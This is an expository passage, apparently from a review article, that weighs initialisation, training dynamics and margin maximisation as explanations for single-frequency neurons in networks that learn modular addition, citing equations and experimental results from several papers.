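Training can also produce frequencies that were weak or absent in the initial embedding. When the embedding started with two strong frequencies, training sometimes revived one of the near-zero frequencies instead of keeping both strong ones. In a more extreme test, the team deleted every frequency from the initial embedding except the one that had finished strongest in a normal run. The network rebuilt several of the deleted frequencies and finished with four. The choice of which frequency to revive may still depend on the MLP's initial weights, which contain all frequencies, but the embedding's initial signals can't account for it.

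Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the competition with an equation. If x is the list of the 29 signals, then

dx/dt = Ax + b

where A describes how each signal affects the growth of the others. Some pairs of frequencies turned out to help each other and others to compete. The equation follows the signals closely, and if A and b were known in advance, it would turn the initial signals into a forecast. But the team fitted them to the first 1,000 steps of training, so the equation describes a run that has already happened.

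Weight decay determines how many frequencies survive. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. As the team increased weight decay, fewer survived. So even if the initial signals influence which frequencies survive, only a few do because of weight decay during training.

Most importantly, Ding's experiments track frequencies in the embedding, not in neurons. A neuron could still mix all the surviving frequencies, so the results don't explain why it would respond to only one.

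A frequency's strength in the weights is a reasonable guide to whether the network uses it. Sager and colleagues ranked the frequencies in two-layer networks at p = 31 by their strength in the first layer. Removing the strongest frequencies lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, for every number from 2 to 14 and in all five seeds.

### Networks that stay partly random

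If useful structure exists before training, a network should be able to work with some of its weights left random. Ding and colleagues froze the embedding at its random starting values and trained only the MLP. The test loss was much lower when the embedding had more than p = 59 dimensions than when it had fewer. (Very small embeddings, with up to 20 dimensions, also did better than medium-sized ones, which the paper leaves unexplained apart from a speculation.)

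The threshold at p follows from linear algebra. To read a circle of frequency k out of the embedding, the MLP needs a list of weights u for which

E_a · u = cos(2πka/p) for every residue a

where E_a is the embedding of a, and a second list that does the same for the sine. Each list has to satisfy p equations and has d adjustable numbers, where d is the embedding's dimension. When d is at least p, random embeddings almost certainly allow an exact solution, so every possible circle is available from the start.

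This supports the initial weights less than it seems to, because the argument isn't specific to circles. With d at least p, suitable weights can produce any list of p numbers, including random answers to memorise. The random embedding contains the circles only in the sense that it keeps the residues distinguishable. The first layer of the MLP can undo the random embedding and treat each residue as a separate input, but the network still has to learn its waves by training.

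Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, did the reverse. They left the attention and MLP weights of two-layer transformers random, and trained only the embeddings and the output weights. At width 1,024 this means training about 200,000 weights and leaving 25 million untouched. The task was addition modulo 199, with 95% of the pairs for training. The results are medians over ten random starts:

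| Width | Trained weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | All | 100% |
| 1,024 | Embeddings and output | 100% |
| 1,024 | Embeddings only | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | Output only | 0.4% |
| 16 | All | 97.2% |
| 16 | Embeddings and output | 1.3% |

Blind guessing would score 0.5%. The random inner layers of a wide transformer are therefore good enough for modular addition if the network can learn to encode its inputs and read its outputs. This makes sense because attention and the MLP can both multiply waves in a by waves in b without training. A wide network has enough of these random products for the output weights to combine them into the right one, but a narrow network doesn't.

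But the periodic structure in these networks still comes from training, which arranges the residues' embeddings in circles, as in fully trained transformers. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output weights, leaving the embeddings random too, the network got 47.9% of its training pairs right but did no better than guessing on the test pairs. At this width, a transformer with random weights everywhere except the output does not contain a usable solution to modular addition.

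Zhong and Andreas also checked whether individual units performed the computation. In the partly random transformers, ten well-chosen directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in the hidden values after the first layer, compared with 21.5% in the fully trained ones. Each direction is a weighted combination of all 1,024 hidden values. The ten most variable single values accounted for only 3.3%. The computation is concentrated in a few directions but spread over nearly all the units, unlike a network with one neuron per frequency.

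These single values come from the lists passed between layers, so the test doesn't directly cover the MLP neurons inside a layer. But those neurons have random input weights that never change, so if the embedding contains several circles, each neuron will normally receive a mixture of all of them. Single-frequency neurons are therefore probably not necessary for modular addition, and a fully trained network would need some training of its inner weights to have them. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training refines the mechanisms available in random layers or finds entirely different ones.

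### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. It holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the full network's performance when trained on its own. To find a ticket, researchers:

1. Train the full network.
2. Delete (prune) the weights that ended up smallest.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values before training.
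4. Train this smaller network.

If the smaller network does well, its initial weights must have been a good starting point. In a stronger version of the hypothesis, some subnetworks perform well even if their weights are never trained.

Ding and colleagues compare their surviving frequencies to winning tickets. Frequencies have the advantage of being defined independently of training, whereas a ticket can be identified only after step 1.

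Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, applied the procedure to addition modulo 67. Their main network was an MLP with a 500-dimensional embedding and 48 hidden neurons, trained on 40% of the pairs. They usually deleted 60% of the weights from a network that had already generalised, and called the remaining subnetwork a grokked ticket. After the reset, the ticket's test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy, so the long delay of grokking largely disappeared. The same happened in a one-layer transformer.

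The team then tested whether a ticket generalises faster only because it has fewer weights or because its weights are smaller in total. Shrinking all the initial weights of a full network to the same total size did not make it generalise as fast as the ticket. Neither did deleting the same number of weights before training with three standard methods (GraSP, SNIP and SynFlow), which choose the weights to delete without using a trained network. These pruned networks did worse than the full network, and sometimes worse than networks pruned at random.

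The pattern of kept and deleted weights therefore matters, partly because of the neurons' frequencies. In the full network, the neurons' input weights still looked random after 2,000 steps and were clearly periodic at 30,000. In the ticket, they were already periodic after 2,000 steps. The pattern of deletions was also periodic, unlike the patterns from the three methods that prune before training.

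So the initial weights in the ticket are a good starting point, but training is needed to identify which ones to keep. Tickets taken before about epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet fully generalised, did not fully generalise either. This is hard to explain if the initial weights alone contain the solution, because every ticket goes back to the same initial weights. Only the pattern of deletions differs between early and late tickets, and that pattern carries information from training. A direct test would apply the same pattern to new random weights. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) describes the tickets as transferable to fresh initial weights. If so, the pattern explains most of the tickets' success.

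Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had memorised its training pairs, then deleted some of its weights without changing the rest. Average test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, so a memorising network can contain a subnetwork that generalises. But the network's weights were no longer the initial ones, and they used gradients from the training data to choose which weights to delete, so this was another form of training.

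For transformers, Hidajat and colleagues divide the ticket into attention that gives enough weight to every relevant input position and MLP weights of a suitable size. They prove that both are necessary for perfect test accuracy in a simplified one-layer transformer. Their theory also suggests that the attention part may develop late because, once the MLP has memorised the training pairs, the loss is close to zero and the attention weights receive almost no gradient until weight decay has weakened the memorised solution. In experiments on algorithmic tasks, supplying a suitable attention pattern worked as well as or better than transferring ordinary lottery tickets. On this account, a random transformer need not start with a complete ticket, because the attention part can emerge during training.

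## The case that training creates the specialisation

Surviving embedding frequencies and lottery tickets are properties of whole networks. A single neuron's weights start as a mixture of all frequencies and often end as a wave of a single frequency. He et al. derived equations for this change in a two-layer network without attention.

### Why very small weights simplify training

For the theory, the team replaced the ReLU used in their main experiments (512 neurons at p = 23) with squaring, assumed training on all 529 pairs, and started from very small weights. They also treated training as gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small, so the weights change smoothly.

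Each of a neuron's 11 frequencies has an input magnitude α and input phase φ, and an output magnitude β and output phase ψ.

While the weights are small, all 23 logits are close to zero, so the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/23 whatever the input. This has two consequences:

- Neurons develop independently. They normally affect each other through the network's predictions, because the gradient shrinks for all of them once some have made the right answers likely. As long as the predictions stay near 1/23, each neuron's gradient depends only on its own weights.
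- Frequencies develop independently too. Squaring a mixture of 11 waves creates products of every pair of waves, but products of two different frequencies cancel over the complete addition table. If some pairs are missing, the cancellation is no longer exact.

The same calculation explains why the output phase ends up at twice the input phase. Gradient descent changes the output weight for an answer c in proportion to the neuron's total activation over the 23 pairs with that answer, compared with the average over all answers. If the input weights contain the wave α cos(wj + φ), with w = 2πk/p, the change is

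pα² cos(wc + 2φ)

So training adds a wave of the same frequency and twice the input phase to the output weights. This is the phase at which the two layers reinforce each other.

### Three equations for each frequency

Let D be the phase misalignment, the angle between ψ and 2φ, measured from 0 to 180 degrees. With a prime for the rate of change, each frequency in each neuron follows

α′ = 2pαβ cos D

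β′ = pα² cos D

D′ = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The third equation follows the paper's appendix. The main text has a minus sign between the two terms in brackets, which the derivation does not support.)

The third equation turns the phases towards alignment when D is between 0 and 180 degrees, because sin D is positive there. At exactly 180 degrees D doesn't move, but a random start almost never lands there. The first two equations make both magnitudes grow when D is below 90 degrees, and they grow fastest when D is zero.

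This creates a feedback loop. As D falls, cos D rises and the magnitudes grow faster. Larger magnitudes then make D fall faster, and each layer's magnitude also speeds up the other's growth. In a simulation by He and colleagues, both magnitudes started at 0.02, stayed nearly flat for about 4,000 steps while the phases aligned, then rose steeply.

When D starts above 90 degrees, the magnitudes shrink at first. Their path is symmetric around the moment when D passes 90 degrees. If D starts at 120 degrees, the magnitudes shrink until D reaches 90, then grow back to exactly their original size by the time D reaches 60. From there the frequency behaves like one that started at 60 degrees, but later.

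The product α²β sin D stays constant throughout, so sin D shrinks as α²β grows. If α and β start equal, sin D has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value by the time β has grown 3.7-fold. The phases can therefore align while the weights are still small enough for the approximation to hold.

### How a 20% head start grows

The effect of size is easiest to see with D = 0 and α = √2·β. Both relations persist during training, and the equations reduce to

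β′ = 2pβ²

A frequency twice as large grows four times as fast. Equivalently, 1/β falls at the constant rate 2p, which is 46 when p = 23. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start with output magnitudes of 0.012 and 0.010. Their reciprocals start at 83.3 and 100, and the gap of 16.7 never changes. As the leader's reciprocal approaches zero, that fixed gap means an ever larger ratio:

| Growth of the leader | Leader's β | Other β | Ratio | Leader's share of their combined energy |
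|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.012 | 0.010 | 1.2 | 59% |
| 2-fold | 0.024 | 0.017 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 10-fold | 0.12 | 0.040 | 3 | 90% |
| 100-fold | 1.2 | 0.057 | 21 | 99.8% |

By the last row, the leading frequency's 20% edge has become a 21-fold one. Training creates the specialisation in the sense that, under these equations, a neuron that started with a 59 to 41 mixture of the two frequencies ends up with almost entirely the leading one.

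However, the small-weight approximation fails well before the last row. If all 512 neurons had grown like this one, with their frequencies and phases evenly spread, the right answer's logit would be about 0.9 above a typical wrong one by the time the leading magnitudes reached 0.12. The network would then give the right answer a probability of roughly 10%, rather than the 4% the approximation assumes. The logits increase with the cube of the weights, so if the weights grew another tenfold, the logits would become a thousand times larger.

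"Competition" is also a loose word for what the equations describe, because the frequencies don't interact in them. The weaker frequency grows almost sixfold in the table, although He and colleagues write in a companion essay that the dominant frequency freezes out the others. In the real network, the gradient fades as the loss approaches zero, which could keep slower frequencies small, but this happens after the stage that the equations cover.

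### Which frequency comes out ahead

He and colleagues call the outcome a lottery and prove a theorem about an idealised version, in which all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude κ in both layers and only their phases are random. For large p, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability within a time of order log p / (pκ).

The main step in the proof is to show that if one frequency starts closer to phase alignment than another, its output magnitude stays at least as large as the other's throughout. The feedback between magnitude and growth widens its lead.

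Real initial weights also differ in magnitude, and the team's simulations show that this matters too. They tracked all 11 frequencies of one neuron from a fully random start. Frequency 7, which started with the smallest misalignment and a fairly large magnitude, came to dominate. When they varied the two starting values systematically, a large magnitude and a small misalignment gave the largest result.

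The companion essay nevertheless concludes that initial phase alignment, rather than magnitude, determines the winning feature. This is true in the theorem only because the theorem sets the magnitudes equal. The three equations allow a direct comparison of the two factors. To reach runaway growth at the same time as a perfectly aligned frequency with α = β, a frequency misaligned by 30 degrees must start 2% larger in both layers. The figure rises to 8% at 60 degrees, 21% at 90 degrees and about 44% at 120 degrees.

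Differences of this size are common. In a random list at p = 23, the two strongest frequencies are expected to hold 27% and 18% of the energy, which corresponds to a difference in magnitude of about 22%. So when the misalignment is below 90 degrees, a modestly larger magnitude can outweigh a poor phase, and a forecast has to account for both magnitude and misalignment.

The comparison also shows that phase alone separates well-aligned frequencies slowly. Among 11 random misalignments, the smallest averages 15 degrees and the second smallest 30. If both frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one at 15 degrees must grow more than 50-fold before it is twice as large as the one at 30. The approximation breaks down once the weights reach a particular size, so it can cover that much growth only if they start extremely small.

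The essay makes a stronger claim, that the final predictor is "entirely determined by the random initialization". With gradient flow on a fixed dataset, this would be true of any network, even one that ended up as a lookup table, because nothing random happens after initialisation. The lottery result is informative because three numbers per frequency (α, β and D) are enough to forecast the outcome without running the training.

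Under the theorem, a neuron with different initial weights would probably end with a different frequency, so initialisation explains which frequency it has. It would still end with a single frequency, so training must explain why it has only one.

Neurons in the two-layer network can specialise without weight decay. In their full-data experiments, He and colleagues used none, and the neurons still became almost perfect cosines. In the embeddings that Ding and colleagues studied, by contrast, every frequency survived unless weight decay removed it. The loss gradient alone can evidently concentrate a neuron's weights on one frequency, even if it wouldn't reduce the number of frequencies in an embedding.

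### What the proofs cover

The lottery theorem is not the main theorem of the paper, and it rests on stronger simplifications:

| Result | Neuron at the start | Conclusion | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation theorem | One frequency | Other frequencies stay negligible | Weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size |
| Alignment theorem | One frequency | D goes to zero | Leaves out the approximation errors |
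| Lottery theorem | All frequencies, equally large | The smallest misalignment leads to dominance | Leaves out the approximation errors |

The preservation theorem is the only one of the three that accounts for the errors from treating every prediction as 1/p. But it assumes that each neuron already has a single frequency, and proves that neurons keep it early in training. It can't explain how a mixture of frequencies becomes a single one. The lottery theorem addresses mixtures, but it applies to the simplified equations, not to the exact training of a finite network.

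The gap matters because dominance requires much growth, while the error control holds only while the weights stay close to their starting size. In the worked example, the leader still has only two-thirds of the combined energy after doubling. The experiments are therefore needed to show that the leader goes on to dominate in real networks.

All three theorems also assume squaring, which He and colleagues found makes training unstable in practice. The same feedback loop causes this instability, but here it acts across neurons. A few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output, so the others never develop properly. They suggest that normalising the gradient can reduce the problem.

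### ReLU and its harmonics

The neurons in most of the experiments use ReLU instead of squaring. To argue that squaring is a fair substitute, the team took a trained ReLU network and changed only its activation function. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part cancels between neurons whose phases are evenly spread. The trained network therefore depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does.

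This shows that the finished weights work with either function, but training may not reach them in the same way with both. Doubling a neuron's input weights quadruples its output under squaring but only doubles it under ReLU. For a ReLU neuron with a single, aligned frequency, growth is therefore proportional to size. If two frequencies grew independently this way, one that started 20% larger would stay 20% larger.

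ReLU neurons still specialise, so something else must separate their frequencies. The cut-off at zero is a plausible cause because it makes the frequencies interact. The strongest wave largely determines which pairs activate the neuron, which could weaken the gradient for the other waves. But the paper proves no lottery theorem for ReLU, so this part of the explanation is still missing.

What it does prove concerns a ReLU neuron that already has one frequency, k. Training then leaks some energy into the harmonics, which are the whole-number multiples of k. The gradient at the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r² compared with the gradient at k. Input weights receive only odd multiples, and output weights receive all of them. (The formal statement swaps the two layers, but its proof and the experiments agree on this version.)

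Multiples wrap around at p, so a harmonic can appear as a low frequency. At p = 23, three times frequency 7 is 21, which is the same wave as frequency 2. In one simulated neuron that started at frequency 1, small components appeared at frequencies 3 and 5 in the input weights and at 2 and 3 in the output weights.

The 1/r² rule gives only the rate of decline for large multiples. The companion essay puts the third harmonic at one-ninth of the main frequency, but by the formulas in the proof, when the phases are aligned, the initial gradient at the third multiple is three-fifths of the main one for the input weights and about one-twelfth for the output weights. These gradients describe only the first departure from a pure wave, and the simulated harmonics ended up much smaller than the main frequency. Still, a ReLU neuron is only approximately single-frequency.

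### Why a transformer is different

The theory describes a network with no attention and no shared embedding, so each neuron can change its waves without affecting any other. In a transformer, all the neurons read from the same embedding, so changing one of the embedding's frequencies alters the input of every neuron.

The number of frequencies in use suggests that this difference matters. If each of 512 neurons at p = 113 independently picked one of 56 frequencies at random, each frequency would have about nine neurons on average, and the chance of any frequency having none would be about half a percent. But the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, which has the same p and number of neurons, relies on only five frequencies.

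Independent lotteries therefore can't fully explain specialisation in transformers. The embedding may first lose most of its frequencies, as in the experiments by Ding and colleagues, and each neuron may then specialise in one of the few that remain. The three equations don't describe this process, although a similar feedback loop could operate inside each neuron.

### Dormant neurons and the input encoding

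Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, also study two-layer networks that start from small weights, but with a squared-error loss. They divide the neurons into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron independently adjusts its weights to match the residual, the part of the correct output that the active neurons don't yet produce. Its growth depends on how well it matches. Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to be active.
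2. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new residual for the remaining dormant neurons.

The loss stays flat for long stretches while dormant neurons align, then drops suddenly each time one becomes active. This description also covers what happens after the first neurons have grown, which the small-weight equations of He and colleagues do not. Once those neurons account for part of the answer, the residual changes, which changes the direction in which the other neurons develop.

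In the framework, a larger starting size speeds up a neuron's activation much less with ReLU than with squaring, as the growth rates above also suggest. Suppose two dormant neurons match the residual equally well but have starting sizes of 0.012 and 0.010. The framework's formulas imply that the larger one becomes active about 17% sooner with squaring, but only 4% sooner with ReLU.

For modular addition with squaring, Kunin and colleagues find that networks learn frequencies in decreasing order of their Fourier coefficients. These coefficients come from the encoding of the input residues, not from the random weights. Their example encoding has three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, so the data favour some frequencies over others.

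The usual setup represents each residue as a one-hot vector, which contains every frequency equally, so the random initial weights can determine the order of the frequencies. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because the input determines the order only when it favours some frequencies.

Kunin and colleagues prove that this two-step procedure matches actual training for diagonal linear networks, a simpler class, as the initial weights approach zero. The match has not been proved in general.

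### An energy with only single-frequency peaks

Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* divides the training of two-layer networks with squared error into three stages. In the first, the output layer fits the training data using the nearly random hidden neurons. In the second, each hidden neuron learns a feature independently. In the third, the neurons interact, and the gradient shifts towards features that the network still lacks.

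The second stage bears most directly on why neurons have a single frequency. Tian proves that each neuron's weights climb an energy function:

E = ½ Σ_c (A_c)²

Here A_c is the neuron's total activation over the training pairs with answer c, after subtracting the average activation from every pair. The energy is high when the neuron's activation varies strongly with the right answer.

Tian finds all the local maxima of this function for a squaring activation, the complete addition table and weights of fixed total size. When p is odd, each maximum is a single frequency, and all have the same height. A neuron that starts as a mixture of frequencies can therefore climb only to a single-frequency maximum. Because the maxima are equally high, which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

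There is a simple reason why mixtures can't be peaks. For a neuron that uses the same weights for both inputs, as in the network of He and colleagues, the formulas above give

E ∝ Σ_k α_k⁴

When the total energy of the waves is fixed, this sum is proportional to the IPR of the input magnitudes, with one entry per frequency. Increasing E therefore increases the neuron's specialisation score. Moving energy from a weaker frequency to a stronger one always raises the sum. An exact tie between two frequencies is unstable, because the slightest shift of energy in either direction also raises the sum.

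Neurons can specialise without a random initial output phase. Tian found that networks at moduli 41, 89 and 127 learned features faster when the output weights started at exactly zero. In the equations of He and colleagues, such a neuron starts with no output phase, and the first training step gives every frequency an output wave with the correct doubled phase. Only the input magnitudes then determine which frequency the neuron specialises in. When the output weights don't start at zero, phase misalignment can also influence which frequency that is.

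Weight decay matters more in Tian's account than in the full-data experiments of He and colleagues. Once the output layer has fitted the training data, the signal still reaching the hidden neurons is roughly proportional to the weight decay. Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of the table at p = 71, using 15 seeds. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

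The difference probably comes from the order in which the layers learn. He and colleagues use tiny initial weights, so both layers develop together while the loss is still high and the gradient is strong enough to shape the hidden neurons. In Tian's networks, the output layer fits the data first, and only the remaining gradient can shape the hidden neurons. Training can create single-frequency neurons in both cases, but in Tian's networks it needs weight decay to continue.

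Tian's result about the peaks covers squaring and similar activation functions, not ReLU, and only the stage in which neurons learn independently. The shape of the energy also depends on the training pairs, and too few pairs can produce peaks that don't generalise. With the complete table, though, the single-frequency peaks follow from addition itself and are the same for every random start.

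## The case that the task itself fixes the solution

The random initial weights and the dynamics of training are two explanations of how a neuron comes to specialise in a single frequency. A third explanation concerns only the end point of training. If single-frequency neurons are the best possible solution under the loss and a penalty on large weights, then thorough enough training should produce them from almost any initial weights.

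### An explicit solution

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition without any training. The network has two layers, no attention and a squaring activation. Each neuron has separate input weights for a and b, and a neuron of frequency k has the weights

- for a: cos(2πka/p + φ₁)
- for b: cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)
- for the answer c: cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

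Here φ₁ and φ₂ are random. If they were equal, the condition on φ₃ would be the familiar requirement that the output phase be twice the input phase.

Each neuron then contributes ½cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) plus unwanted waves with random phases. When N neurons cover all frequencies equally, the wanted terms add up to N/2 at the right answer and almost cancel at every wrong one. The sum of the unwanted waves grows only in proportion to √N, so the solution becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

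Gromov also trained such networks at p = 97 on 49% of the pairs, using plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regularisation. The networks grokked, and their weights came close to the formula, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. Trained networks needed fewer neurons than the formula to reach perfect accuracy, because training can tune the phases to cancel better than random phases do. In one run with AdamW, the average IPR kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%, but levelled off below the formula's value.

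The formula isn't the only solution, though. The same kind of weights also works with ReLU in wider networks, as Gromov found by experiment and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves in the limit of infinite width. The proof holds for any non-zero frequencies, so even one frequency shared by all neurons would be enough in a wide enough network.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct a solution in which each neuron's energy is spread evenly over all frequencies. It is a lookup table with two neurons for each pair (a, b), whose outputs cancel unless both inputs match, and it can store any table, even one filled with random answers. So the task alone doesn't force a network to use frequency-specialised neurons, and something else must favour them.

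### Margins and the penalty on large weights

Morwani and colleagues give the margin as the reason. The margin on one pair is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, and the margin of the whole network is the smallest of these over the table. Scaling up all the weights also scales up the logits, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same total size. The margin at a fixed weight size is called the normalised margin.

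Suppose training minimises

average cross-entropy + λ · (size of the weights)^r

with r a fixed positive power. Once the network gets every pair right, larger weights reduce the cross-entropy further but increase the penalty. If λ is tiny, the best compromise has large weights and large logit gaps. The loss on a pair then shrinks roughly like e^(−margin), so the pairs with the smallest margin account for nearly all the remaining loss. The most economical way to reduce it is to make the smallest margin as wide as possible for the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues (2019), which says that as λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the best solutions approaches the maximum.

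The result depends on how one measures size. Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm:

‖θ‖ = (Σ_i ‖ω_i‖³)^(1/3)

Here ω_i is the list of all 3p weights of neuron i, and ‖ω_i‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, and the norm also counts each neuron by the cube of ‖ω_i‖. A network with a fixed norm can therefore produce the same total output with one neuron or a hundred, and the proof depends on this flexibility.

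### Why the widest margin uses every frequency

The theorem covers networks with at least 4(p−1) neurons and the complete addition table. The maximum normalised margin is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

In every network that reaches it, each neuron has a single frequency, with pure cosines in all three lists of weights and the same phase condition as in Gromov's formula. Every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron of each such network.

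The proof starts by replacing the smallest margin with an average over all pairs and all wrong answers, which can't be lower. This average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so one can look for the best neuron on its own. Let A_k, B_k and C_k be the magnitudes of frequency k in a neuron's three lists, and D_k the mismatch φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ at that frequency. The neuron's contribution is proportional to

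Σ_k A_k B_k C_k cos D_k

When the phases align, every cosine equals 1, leaving a sum of products of three magnitudes. The budget limits the sum of the squared magnitudes, so the sum of products is largest when a neuron puts all its energy into one frequency. A neuron that splits its energy evenly between two frequencies contributes 2 · (½)^(3/2), or about 71%, of what a single-frequency neuron of the same size does. Tian's energy function favours single frequencies for a similar reason, but it describes neurons during training.

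The average equals the smallest margin only if all wrong answers get the same logit. Logits that are high for one answer and equal for all the others contain every frequency. Each neuron can supply only one frequency, so the network needs neurons at all of them. Morwani and colleagues built such a network with eight neurons per frequency, which gives the width of 4(p−1). *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* uses only one neuron, far below this width, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

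The lookup table also gives all wrong answers the same logit, but its margin is small relative to the size of its weights. By direct calculation, its normalised margin is at most 0.385/p², which is about a sixth of the maximum at p = 71.

Morwani and colleagues then trained networks of 500 neurons at p = 71, where a random list of weights has an average top-frequency share of about 12%. With squaring as the activation and an L2,3 penalty, the share ended at almost exactly 100% for every neuron, and the margin approached the theoretical maximum. With ReLU and an ordinary L2 penalty (on the sum of squared weights), the shares ended around 90%. In both cases the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

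### Sums of more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the theorem to sums of n numbers modulo p. The activation becomes the n-th power and the norm becomes L2,n+1. The conclusion is the same, with one frequency per neuron and every frequency in use, provided the network has at least

2^(2n−2) · (p−1)

neurons. The wave cos(2πk(a₁ + … + a_n)/p) expands into products of n sines and cosines. Allowing for the output waves as well, the construction uses 2^n products for each frequency and 2^(n−1) neurons for each product. Multiplying by the (p−1)/2 frequencies gives the required width, although Li and colleagues say a smaller one might be enough. For n = 2 the formula gives 4(p−1) again.

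They tested the case n = 4 and p = 47 with exactly the 2,944 neurons that the formula requires, training on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Before training, the neurons had the scattered spectra of random weights, with an expected top-frequency share of 16%. After training, the share was close to 1 for all neurons, and the neurons were spread almost evenly across the 23 frequencies. The results were similar for three numbers at p = 97 and for five at p = 23. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) also reports periodic neurons in a network that grokked sums of four numbers at p = 11.

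The extension is good evidence that the result isn't limited to adding two numbers. However, the spectra before and after training show only that the end state matches the theorem, not that the network reached that state because of its margin.

### A few frequencies already suppress wrong answers

The theorem says that the best network uses all frequencies, but not how much a network loses by using fewer. McCracken and colleagues address this by assuming that neurons have single frequencies and that m frequencies, drawn at random, contribute equally to the logits. The right answer then scores m. For every wrong answer to score at least δm less, with probability at least ρ, they require

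m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½, this reduces to m > ln p, or m > 4.7 for p = 113. A wrong answer's total score comes close to the correct answer's only if it scores high at nearly every frequency. Each extra random frequency reduces the chance of that by a roughly constant factor, so the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the number of wrong answers.

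The derivation replaces cosines with parabolas, which is inaccurate for large angles, and the paper calls the prediction a heuristic. But one can calculate the scores directly for the five key frequencies of the p = 113 transformer. If all five are equally strong, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, score 2.59. The gap is 48% of the right answer's score, about three times what the formula requires.

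### Does training reach the optimum?

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that the margin theorem describes the best solution but not when its structure forms. Wei's theorem has the same limitation because it concerns the lowest point of the penalised loss, and gradient descent may stop elsewhere.

Morwani and colleagues answer mainly with their experiments, in which training did approach the maximum margin. To achieve this, they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. Li and colleagues defend studying the optimum as a substitute for analysing training, which is difficult. This is a good reason to study the optimum, but it doesn't show that networks reach it.

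Morwani and colleagues also cite theorems about training such networks without any penalty. Once the loss is low enough, the weights drift towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though this may be only a local optimum. According to research that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan summarise, with a large initial scale α and a small weight decay λ, the move to a maximum-margin solution takes a time of order (ln α)/λ. Halving the weight decay would therefore roughly double that time.

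The strongest evidence against margins as the general cause is that neurons can specialise without this pressure. Gromov trained networks with squared error and no penalty, so the cross-entropy argument doesn't apply to them. The equations of He and colleagues favour one frequency while the weights are still tiny, long before a few small margins dominate the loss. Single frequencies evidently grow fastest and also make the best final solution, so finding them in a trained network doesn't show which of these properties caused the specialisation.

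### Five frequencies or fifty-six

The theorem predicts that all frequencies appear, but the p = 113 transformer relies on only five of 56. The prediction holds well in two-layer networks without an embedding. In addition to the experiments above, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that a network of 1,024 neurons trained on the full table at modulus 15 uses every frequency nearly equally.

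McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. At moduli from 59 to 66, ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no embedding learned all the frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers say they don't know why.

Another objection to the theorem is that it uses the L2,3 norm, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Morwani and colleagues chose the L2,3 norm because a squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights. A ReLU neuron's output grows with the square of its weights, so by the same logic its matching norm is the ordinary L2 norm. Their ReLU experiment fits this reasoning, since the network was trained with an L2 penalty and used all frequencies. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, however.

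A trainable embedding adds a third set of weights that multiplies the other two. The output at one frequency then grows with the cube of its weights, while the L2 penalty still grows with the square. If F frequencies share a fixed budget equally, each produces an output proportional to F^(−3/2), and their total is proportional to 1/√F. Using more frequencies therefore separates the answers better but weakens the total output. A direct calculation for p = 113, which ignores attention and the harmonics of ReLU, gives these margins relative to a network with all 56 frequencies:

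| Frequencies in use | ReLU, no embedding | ReLU, trainable embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 5 (the transformer's key frequencies) | 48% | 160% |
| 56 | 100% | 100% |

With an embedding, the five key frequencies give a wider margin than all 56. The optimum could explain why transformers use few frequencies, if one calculates it for the right architecture and penalty. Stronger weight decay also left fewer frequencies in the experiments by Ding and colleagues. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) concludes that an L2 penalty favours simpler solutions for networks with quadratic activations trained with squared error. Still, the table only compares possible end points, and the weight decay in the AdamW optimiser is not exactly an L2 penalty.

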